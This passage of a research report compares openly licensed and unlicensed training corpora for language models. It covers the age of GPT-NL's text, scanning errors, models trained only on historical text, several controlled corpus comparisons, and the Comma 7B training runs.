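Open licensing keeps adding recent material. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but their estimate leaves out the old books and one collection of court decisions, which lacked reliable dates. Software makes up 63% of the raw corpus, so the estimate probably reflects the age of code more than the age of prose.

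### The age of GPT-NL's text

Old books and newspapers make up 76% of GPT-NL's 207.1 billion English tokens. They come from three historical collections: 132 billion tokens of public-domain text from Common Corpus, 17.6 billion from American Stories, and 7.5 billion from Library of Congress books.

American Stories is a collection of newspapers, as the title of the original work in van Oort and colleagues' bibliography shows, although their overview calls it "U.S. public domain literature". Its newspapers also vary in age. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier series of models trained on it, with cutoff dates from 1900 to 1963, so some of the newspapers must date from between those years. Even without American Stories, the other two collections make up 67% of the English text.

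Almost all the remaining 50 billion English tokens come from research papers. Van Oort and colleagues name these papers, along with EU documents and laws, as the most recent material they selected from existing collections. A model trained only on this corpus would learn from a lot of modern English, but nearly all of it would be in the style of a journal article.

The Dutch part, by contrast, is mostly newer text, even though the same licence rule applies. The national library and the archives supply only 11% of the tokens, and much of the rest is recent official text, including more than 750,000 court documents from this century.

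### Missing facts, outdated facts and old language

Text from before 1931 contains nothing about digital computers, the Second World War or the European Union. If the recent part of a corpus does not cover such a subject either, the model cannot learn about it. A developer can fill this gap with newer text, such as licensed news.

Outdated facts are harder to deal with because they add errors to the training data. A medical handbook from 1905 may recommend a treatment doctors have since abandoned, and more recent papers in the corpus will contradict it. Van Oort and colleagues list contradictory data among the main causes of hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. Newer text may outweigh the old claim, but the claim stays in the corpus.

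The age of the text also affects the attitudes it contains, as with the harmful material in the Dutch archives. Van Oort and colleagues generally repeat high-risk collections less often during training to limit the effect.

The language has changed too. English writers used to spell "today" as "to-day" and "connection" as "connexion", and Dutch spelling reforms changed "mensch" to "mens". A model that learns mostly from old text may assign lower probabilities to modern wording, even when the subject is familiar. Software that splits text into tokens may also break old spellings into more pieces, so the same sentence takes up more of the training run.

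### Scanning errors

Almost all old text began on paper, and optical character recognition (OCR) software had to turn images of the pages into characters. OCR works poorly on faded ink, unusual typefaces and newspaper columns. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) show part of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as their model received it, with "Because" as "J)ecause" and "everything" as "everytliinff".

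Levine and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors by training models on two versions of the same pre-1931 texts, one typed out by people and one produced by conventional OCR. For the same amount of computation, the OCR version gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the typed version, averaged over 63 tests. Simple rules for cleaning up common errors raised this to 68%. A model can therefore learn much less from a scanned collection than from the same number of tokens of clean text.

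The Common Pile's filter for scanning errors uses word frequencies from a very large sample of text. Each word in a document gets a score, the logarithm of its probability in that sample. With natural logarithms, a word that makes up a twentieth of all text scores about −3, and one that appears once in a million words scores about −14. A string such as "everytliinff" scores far lower, because almost nobody writes it on purpose. The filter ignores word order and removes documents whose score is too low. The threshold for old books is −20. As an average per word, that corresponds to a word that appears about once in 500 million words.

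That threshold is lenient and suited to catching documents that are mostly garbage. The table shows how much text remained after all of the developers' cleaning, which included removing duplicates and, for some sources, text in other languages.

| Source | Before cleaning (GB) | After cleaning (GB) | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity Heritage Library | 96 | 35 | 64% |
| US books from before 1929 | 73.8 | 46.3 | 9% |
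| Library of Congress books | 47.8 | 35.6 | 5% |
| Project Gutenberg | 26.2 | 20.1 | 23% |

The error filter removed at most 5% of the Library of Congress books and 9% of the pre-1929 ones, since those figures cover every reason for removal. Most books with occasional errors presumably remain. The filter also misses errors that produce real words, such as "he" for "be", and pages where the software read straight across two newspaper columns.

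Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts. Levine's group is developing its own OCR system for historical text. Van Oort and colleagues dropped Utrecht archive documents that showed signs of poor text recognition. The text in American Stories was extracted with software designed for newspaper layouts, so it may be cleaner than text from most scanned newspapers.

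### Nine years of web text

The best-controlled experiment on the age of training text used web pages, not old books. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a different version of a web corpus, ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years.

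Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pre-training text and the test. The drop was largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points per year. It remained even when the further training used examples from the same year as the test. Scores fell whether the test was older or newer than the pre-training text, but they fell faster when it was newer.

The four versions span only nine years, and nothing suggests that the decline continues in a straight line for a century, so it would be a mistake to multiply 0.41 by 95 and predict a loss of 39 points from public-domain books. The effect also depended on model size, and models with 20 million parameters showed almost none. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to use subtle differences between periods. If so, an experiment with small models could understate the harm that old text does to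 a large one.

Other researchers have found the same kind of decline. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish from before 1918, summarises work in which larger models did not overcome the decline, and another study in which further pre-training recovered only part of the loss. The second result suggests that developers who train on old text first may not be able to correct the problem with a little recent text afterwards.

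### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on historical text, mainly to study the past or to test whether a model can predict events it has not read about. Talkie, by Levine and colleagues, is especially relevant because its training text ends at the US public-domain cutoff for 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

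Levine and colleagues also trained a comparison model on modern web pages from FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse on average, particularly on tests of knowledge. The gap roughly halved when they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

Missing facts explain much of the difference, but not all. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects account for the rest. Their comparison cannot separate these causes because the two models' texts differ in age, subject, style and cleanliness.

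Luo and colleagues provide better evidence on style. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model must choose the ending that makes sense for an everyday situation from four options. They kept only questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and then had a modern AI model rewrite some of these in 1800s prose. For example, "baking cookies" became baking biscuits at the hearth.

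| Model | Training text | All questions | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Changing the style affected scores far more than changing the subjects, which made little difference. The modern models lost 7 and 12 points, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 gained about 4. Talkie's gain was too small to be statistically significant. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the rewritten set is smaller than the one before it and its old-style prose is an AI model's imitation. The table also can't be used to rank training texts, because the models differ in size and in how much text they were trained on.

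Training a model on old text does not even guarantee that it knows the past well. Luo and colleagues asked models about events from before their cutoffs and counted an answer as correct if it included the right year and some accurate detail. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions scored 6.2%, and Talkie's scored 34.5%. A modern model selected the questions from those it could answer, which probably made the historical models look worse.

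*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, has a similar result. Talkie did best when the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, because modern models tended to give modern wording higher probabilities. But when models had to produce the answers, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3. Those two models are much more powerful, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of old text, but it does show that a model can learn a great deal about earlier periods without training mainly on books of the time.

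### Mixing old and recent text

None of these experiments tests a corpus like GPT-NL's, which mixes old and recent text. Talkie is closer to a worst case, since it had no recent text to learn from. A model also trained on 48 billion tokens of research papers could learn about computers and antibiotics from them, so old text should harm it less than it harmed Talkie. The experiments do not show how much less, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study different proportions of sources.

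The evidence on language understanding gives developers some reason to keep old text. If models learn grammar and simple reasoning about as well from century-old books as from web pages, a developer short of recent text could use the books for those skills and newer sources for facts. The style results are a reason against using old text to train a chatbot, whose users write modern English.

In a small experiment in *Chronologic*, further training on text from the period significantly improved a modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions about the past. A developer with mostly public-domain books would train in the opposite order, starting with old text, and needs to know whether the model can then adapt equally well to the present.

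Developers can also control how much old text a model sees. The four old-book sources make up about 7% of the Common Pile after cleaning, but Kandpal and colleagues used some of them so sparingly that the four together supply only 2.1% of the training tokens. None of the four appears in the final stage of training. The developers decided how much of each source to use partly from test scores, and because standard tests are in modern English, this may have led them to undervalue the books slightly.

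GPT-NL has less room to reduce the share of historical text in its English data. If its developers cut the three historical collections to 2% of the English text without repeating any other text, the English total would fall from 207 billion tokens to about 51 billion.

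## Controlled comparisons of licensed and unlicensed corpora

Corpora that differ in licence tend to differ in subject and date too, so researchers can rarely tell from one model's weak score which of the three caused it. They can narrow down the cause by training several models of the same design on the same number of tokens, each from a different corpus. Differences in the scores then come mostly from the data, but the corpora may still differ in licence, subject, quality and amount of distinct text at once.

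### One model design and seven corpora

Before training two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues compared the Comma dataset, their cleaned and reweighted version of the Common Pile, with six other corpora. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of the seven. KL3M, Common Corpus and the Open License Corpus, a smaller collection from 2023, also aim to contain only text that is free to use. The other three corpora are largely unlicensed. The Pile combines 22 sources, OSCAR consists of lightly filtered web pages, and FineWeb consists of web pages filtered much more thoroughly.

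The models took seven multiple-choice tests without worked examples. ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, such as algebra, medicine and law. OpenBookQA combines elementary science with general knowledge. The other four test common sense. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sensible ending to an everyday situation, and in PIQA it chooses the better of two ways to do something practical, such as separating an egg yolk from the white. CommonsenseQA covers ordinary objects and places, and SocialIQA covers people's motives and reactions.

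| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 29.0 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
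| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Comma dataset | 38.0 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 |

The averages are unweighted means of the seven scores. Kandpal and colleagues' published averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.

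The model trained on the Comma dataset outscores those trained on the other three licensed corpora on every test. It also beats the Pile model by 1.3 points on average, so ignoring licences does not guarantee a better model. The FineWeb model scores highest, 3.2 points above the Comma model. With random guessing counted as zero, the Comma model achieves about three quarters of the FineWeb model's score.

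HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA account for about 90% of that gap, with differences of 8.3, 7.6 and 4.0 points. The two models tie on ARC. The Comma model leads by 0.4 points on MMLU, but that lead means little because models this small barely beat guessing on the test. The difference on OpenBookQA is also weak evidence, because the Comma model got only nine fewer of the 500 questions right.

Kandpal and colleagues write that the Comma model did worse than the Pile model on HellaSwag too, but it scored 4.1 points higher in their results. It scored lower than the Pile model only on PIQA and CommonsenseQA.

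### Everyday knowledge and coverage

One would expect this pattern from a corpus with many research papers but few blogs, tutorials or articles about hobbies. The Comma model loses most on tests that draw on this kind of everyday writing. Many of HellaSwag's questions come from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and PIQA's were inspired by Instructables, where people post do-it-yourself projects. The Comma model did not lose on science, which suggests that licensed text is not simply worse.

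A further training run supports this explanation. The Comma dataset includes some task data, such as questions with answers, which makes up about 0.5% of its training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues suspected that this data might give their model an unfair advantage, so they trained another model without it. The average score fell by only 0.7 points and was still higher than that of the model trained on the Pile. But the HellaSwag score fell by 2.3 points and the PIQA score by 2.0. Apparently, a very small amount of relevant text can noticeably affect scores on these tests.

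Coverage does not explain all of FineWeb's lead. OSCAR also consists of ordinary web pages, including many recipes and hobby sites, but its model scored 7.4 points lower than FineWeb's on HellaSwag and only 0.9 points higher than Comma's. On average, FineWeb's model beats OSCAR's by 3.0 points, nearly as much as it beats Comma's. FineWeb and OSCAR differ mainly in how their developers selected and cleaned the pages, so careful filtering of unlicensed text may matter about as much as having it.

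The tests may also favour the Comma dataset slightly, because Kandpal and colleagues set the weights of its sources partly by scores on these same tests. FineWeb may have had a similar advantage, since its developers originally chose these tests for their own experiments. Common Corpus was probably at a disadvantage because all the tests are in English and less than half of its text is. No test measured programming, although the Comma dataset contains a lot of code.

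Each model trained on 28 billion tokens, an amount that most licensed corpora can easily supply. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the text's mix and quality, but not the effect of having less text.

KL3M is the only corpus in the table that excludes share-alike text, and it has the lowest score. This is only weak evidence that excluding such text lowers scores, because Common Corpus and the Open License Corpus both include share-alike text from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, yet score only 1.5 and 1.1 points higher. KL3M also consists mostly of company filings, which is enough to explain a poor score on questions about everyday life.

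### Three tiers of licence

An earlier experiment varied the licence rule within a single corpus. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built the Open License Corpus and divided it into three tiers, each of which includes the one before:

1. Public-domain text, with 31.4 billion tokens, of which 86% are legal.
2. The same text plus material under permissive software licences, mostly code, for a total of 99.6 billion tokens.
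3. All of this plus text whose licence requires credit, including share-alike text, for a total of 228.3 billion tokens.

A separate 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each tier and compared with Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text it has not seen. At each position, the model has given some probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

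perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect prediction would score 1.

Min and colleagues measured perplexity on 14 kinds of text. The table shows eleven of them.

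| Test text | Public domain | Plus permissive software | Plus credit-required text | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court cases | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Old books | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Code on GitHub | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Hacker News discussions | 38.0 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 28.2 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
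| Books3, mostly copyrighted | 27.2 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Clinical notes | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The licensed models came close to Pythia on the kinds of text they had trained on, and the model trained only on public-domain text beat it on court cases. The licensed models were far behind on news, emails and reviews. Adding permissively licensed code to the training data greatly improved results on GitHub, even though most of the test code was not under a permissive licence. This is encouraging for developers who filter code by licence, because the models could apply what they had learned from permissive code to other code.

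To see whether differences in perplexity affected practical use, Min and colleagues also tested the middle-tier model on ten classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The model averaged 57.0%, against 70.8% for Pythia. They then reduced the gap by giving the model access to a separate store of text while it ran.

### Word overlap as a measure of coverage

Min and colleagues also tested the coverage explanation more directly. For each test domain, they looked for the part of their corpus that shared the most short word sequences with it. They then calculated how far the middle-tier model was behind Pythia, as a fraction of the middle-tier model's perplexity. The gap was 48% for emails and only 2% for court cases.

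The correlation between overlap and the size of the gap was −0.72, so domains with more overlap tended to have smaller gaps. Overlap accounts for about half of the variation between domains (r² = 0.52). The relationship is strong but based on a small number of domains. On average, the closest part of the Open License Corpus had 17% overlap with the test text, compared with 28% for the Pile.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the licensed models, because most of the test texts come from the Pile, and Pythia had trained on other text from the same sources. The news, Amazon review and clinical note test sets came from elsewhere, and Pythia still predicted all three better, so this overlap does not fully explain its lead. However, a quarter of the Pile is general web text, which probably includes news and product reviews.

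### Wikipedia in the third tier

The difference between the second and third tiers is the closest thing to a published measurement of how much share-alike text helps. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange first appear in the third tier. Average perplexity falls from 17.3 to 16.0, but about half of this improvement comes from the Wikipedia test. The larger corpus improves predictions for seven of the 14 kinds of text and makes them slightly worse for the other seven, including reviews, emails and old books.

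These results don't establish that losing Wikipedia mostly makes a model worse at writing like Wikipedia, because the third tier adds much more than Wikipedia. Of its roughly 129 billion additional tokens, 70 billion come from research papers, 37 billion from Wikipedia and 21 billion from Stack Exchange. The papers probably contributed more than either website to the better predictions for medical grants and clinical notes.

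The licences of those papers are also unclear, because Min and colleagues label them CC BY-SA in their list of sources but CC BY elsewhere. If most are CC BY, as in the Common Pile's collection of papers, a permissive-only rule like GPT-NL's would keep them and exclude only the two websites. A corpus under that rule would fall somewhere between the second and third tiers.

The third-tier model also trained for longer, on 350 billion tokens compared with 250 billion for the second-tier model, counting repeated text. Some of the improvement may come from this 40% increase in training. The additional text also reduced the share of legal text and old books in the mixture, which may be why predictions for those got worse. The experiment shows that the third tier as a whole is useful, but does not separate the effects of share-alike text, research papers and longer training.

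### MixtureVitae and practice questions

Nguyen and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on MixtureVitae and several rival corpora. They kept the model design and training settings fixed and used up to 300 billion tokens, more than ten times the number in the Comma comparison. On the average of ten general tests, the largest MixtureVitae model clearly beat those trained on the Comma dataset and Common Corpus. Two heavily filtered web corpora, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, did best, though MixtureVitae came close to DCLM by the end of training.

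Results on individual tests match the earlier pattern. MixtureVitae did well on ARC and MMLU. On HellaSwag and PIQA it was level with Comma and both trailed the unlicensed corpora, so longer training did not remove the weakness in everyday knowledge.

MixtureVitae's most striking results were in mathematics and programming. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python programs. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a word limit.

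| Training data (300 billion tokens) | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 32% | 38% | 19% |
| Comma dataset | 6% | 13% | 22% | 19% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| C4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 3% | 2% | 0% | 9% |

MixtureVitae includes a large amount of mathematics, reasoning and instruction data, much of it written by language models. It even includes the training questions published with GSM8K. The other corpora contain much less of this material or none, so MixtureVitae's results should not be credited to its licences.

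Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this data mattered by training models on 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. Removing the mathematics, reasoning and instruction data lowered the MBPP score from 34% to 14% and the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, about the same as for the web corpora. Removing the web pages instead lowered the GSM8K score only to 41%. Oddly, the model followed instructions slightly better without the instruction data, scoring 19% rather than 14%.

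The high scores do not seem to come from memorised test answers. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded every test question that shared a long sequence of words with the training data, the GSM8K score barely changed. The model had apparently learned to solve this type of problem from many examples.

Similarly, the Comma dataset leads the web corpora in programming because it contains a lot of code, whereas C4 and DCLM consist mainly of web pages. Both comparisons mix the effect of the licence with the effect of the subject matter. MixtureVitae's largest single source is Wikipedia, which is share-alike, so its results don't show how a corpus without share-alike text would perform.

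### Norwegian books and newspapers

The best evidence on the value of copyrighted publishing comes from Norway. Norwegian publishers had asked the government for payment if AI developers used their work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out what that work contributes. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without the publishers' work, with the rights holders' consent.

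The base corpus has 40 billion words, and the extended corpus has 82 billion, including most of the books and newspapers ever published in Norwegian. The researchers trained one model on each from scratch, for the same number of steps, and tested both on 28 Norwegian tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. The extended model scored 6.73% higher on average. This is a percentage of the base model's score, so it is not comparable with the percentage-point differences in the Comma experiment.

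De la Rosa and colleagues trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on different selections of publications to find out which ones helped.

| Additional text | Size (billion words) | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
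| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone provided nearly all of the benefit, although they were one of the smaller selections. This is a problem for developers who train only on permissively licensed data, because they can use very little recent journalism. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked suitable tests of creative writing, so the lower score does not show that novels are useless for training.

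The gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because each of these models had about 16% more training than the base model, and some of the improvement may come from that. Comparisons between the selections do not have this problem, since all of them received the same additional training.

The 6.73% figure has a different weakness. The extended model had twice as much distinct text as the base model, and some of that text had nothing to do with publishers. Books and newspapers account for only 26 of the 42 billion words the extended corpus adds. De la Rosa and colleagues also added more text in English and other languages, mainly from the web, to keep the balance of languages constant.

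The advantage nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. They suggest that a model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more of it, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may have included similar books and articles, in which case the base version had already benefited from copyrighted publishing. Further training on about 5,000 instructions also reduced the gap between the two models trained from scratch.

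After seeing the findings, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers that the base corpus had included under an older agreement. De la Rosa and colleagues removed about a billion words of these newspapers, roughly 2.5% of the base corpus, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the earlier ones. Losing a small part of the available news may therefore reduce performance very little, even if news as a whole is valuable.

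The experiment shows what publishers' books and newspapers add to a web corpus. It doesn't measure the full loss caused by a licence filter, because the base corpus contains ordinary web pages that KL3M's and GPT-NL's licence rules would exclude. Books and newspapers might add more to a corpus with hardly any web text, but nobody has tested this in Norwegian.

### Permissive code and open medical articles

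Code allows a cleaner comparison, since the subject stays roughly the same whatever the licence. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) trained 350-million-parameter models on Python files from GitHub. They trained one group of models on files from all the repositories they had collected and the other only on permissively licensed files, using about 236 billion tokens for each model.

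For the main test, a model wrote many programs for each HumanEval problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts would work.

| Cleaning of the Python files | All licences | Permissive only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates removed | 36.7% | 27.2% |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Files with test problems also removed | 45.5% | 36.0% |

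The permissive models solved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer problems than the all-licence models. On MBPP, the gap was about 6 points after near-duplicates were removed. But removing near-duplicates raised the permissive model's HumanEval score by almost 10 points, enough to match the all-licence model trained on uncleaned files and two earlier models of similar size, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. A developer with permissive code can recover much of the lost performance through better cleaning, though a competitor can clean unlicensed code too.

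The main problem with this comparison is that the corpora differ in size as well as licence. Before near-duplicates were removed, the all-licence corpus had 738 gigabytes of Python and the permissive one had 191. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the permissive model saw the same files much more often. Training a model on a random sample of the all-licence corpus, cut to the size of the permissive one, would have shown whether the licence itself makes any difference, but Kocetkov and colleagues did not do this.

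The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of excluding copyleft code, because most of the code the permissive filter removed had no stated licence. The licence detector found no licence for 82% of the repositories, while each common version of the GPL accounted for less than 1%. A few files under weaker copyleft licences were also included in the permissive corpus by mistake, but they made up less than 0.5% of its Python.

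In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. A filter that accepted only CC BY, CC0 and public-domain articles kept 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles. With the same training settings, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with all the articles (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1), or about 15 more mistakes in 1,218 questions. All the articles are about medical trials, so subject is unlikely to explain much of the loss, but the filter also removed almost half of the examples. Training on 1,431 articles chosen at random would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer examples. Qwen3-4B-Base had also already learned from a huge amount of undisclosed text, so the result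 is little evidence about pre-training on licensed text alone.

### The missing test of share-alike text

None of these studies isolates the effect of share-alike text. They either remove it together with unlicensed or non-commercial text, or compare corpora that also differ in many other ways.

The experiment would not be difficult. Kandpal and colleagues have already removed the task data from the Comma dataset and trained a new 1.7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Somebody could do the same with the Wikimedia projects, Stack Exchange and the independent wikis. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a run of this size needs less than 1% as much as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

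The choice of replacement text would affect the result. If the researchers replaced Wikipedia with more research papers, a lower score might reflect the extra papers as well as the missing encyclopedia. They could try several replacements, such as a proportional increase in everything else, or more text from public-domain encyclopedias and CC BY textbooks. They would also need several runs of each version, because a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

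The standard tests may also miss much of the loss. HellaSwag and PIQA are about everyday situations, and an encyclopedia is not an obvious source of practical knowledge such as how to fix a bicycle. Leaving out Wikipedia would be more likely to affect answers to questions about particular people, places and events, such as which river runs through a small town or who won an election in 1987. To measure the effect of leaving out Stack Exchange, the researchers would need questions about practical problems, including programming, which none of the seven tests in the Comma comparison covers.

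## Full-size training runs and the repetition of scarce data

The small models in those comparisons trained on at most 300 billion tokens, which several licensed corpora can supply. Full-size models now train on trillions. A developer who accepts only licensed text may run out of good material well before that, and then has to stop early or reuse text.

### The two Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile: Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. Both closely follow the design of Meta's Llama models. The team also built a new tokenizer from the corpus, so that no part of the system depended on unlicensed text.

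Each run had a long main stage and a short closing stage on the best sources. The developers averaged ten versions of the model saved during the closing stage, which lasted about 38 billion tokens in the one-trillion-token run.

| Source | Share of main stage | Share of closing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest collection of research papers | 27.4% | 12.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Code | 13.0% | 17.0% |
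| Creative Commons web pages | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| Wikimedia projects | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Discussions of code on GitHub | 6.1% | 0% |
| US patents | 4.1% | 0% |
| PubMed Central | 3.7% | 0% |
| ArXiv papers | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Open-access books | 1.8% | 16.0% |
| Task data | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Other sources | 9.7% | 1.8% |

The sources the developers used six times supplied about 74% of the tokens in the main mixture. For the two-trillion-token run, they had no new text to add, so they used both mixtures twice. The model therefore trained on some small sources 16 times, 12 in the main stage and four in the closing one. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this much repetition is excessive and that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would probably give a better model.

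### Scores against models with the same budget

Kandpal and colleagues compared each Comma model with models from 2023 and 2024 that were about the same size and had trained on the same number of tokens, but of unlicensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B, a newer Alibaba model trained on 36 trillion tokens, to show what current methods could achieve.

The table shows results for five of the 11 tests and two averages. A programming problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. The average in the last column excludes the two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

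| Model | Tokens (trillions) | ARC (hard questions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 | 42.8 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 44.5 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| StableLM | 1 | 50.8 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 | 46.5 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
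| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 44.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 | 52.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
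| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma v0.1-1T has the highest average score of the models trained on one trillion tokens, but only because of the two programming tests. Without them, its average is about a point below those of four of the five other models. Kandpal and colleagues say that it scored highest on more than half of the tests, which is true when it is compared with the three models in their main chart. When StableLM and OpenLLaMA are included, it scores highest on five of the 11 tests.

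The full-size models are still weak in everyday knowledge, as the small models were. Comma v0.1-1T is at least 7 points behind every rival on HellaSwag and at least 5 behind on PIQA. Doubling the training raised its scores by less than 2 points on each test, so more passes over the same text do little to make up for the missing blogs and how-to guides.

Doubling the training tokens helped much more on MMLU, where the score rose by 7.4 points, and on HumanEval, where it rose by 7.7, but the ARC-Challenge score fell by 7. Repetition may not have caused that fall, because the longer run also processed four times as many tokens per weight update. Two additional one-trillion-token runs with the same change scored only 45.2 and 47.2 on ARC-Challenge.

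In the first third of one of these additional runs, two thirds of the tokens came from patents and nearly a fifth from old books. The best sources came last. The run averaged 53.5, against 53.8 for a run that used the normal mixture throughout. Developers with a lot of weaker text may therefore be able to use it early in training with little loss in performance, provided that enough good text remains for the later stages.

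### The value of repeated text

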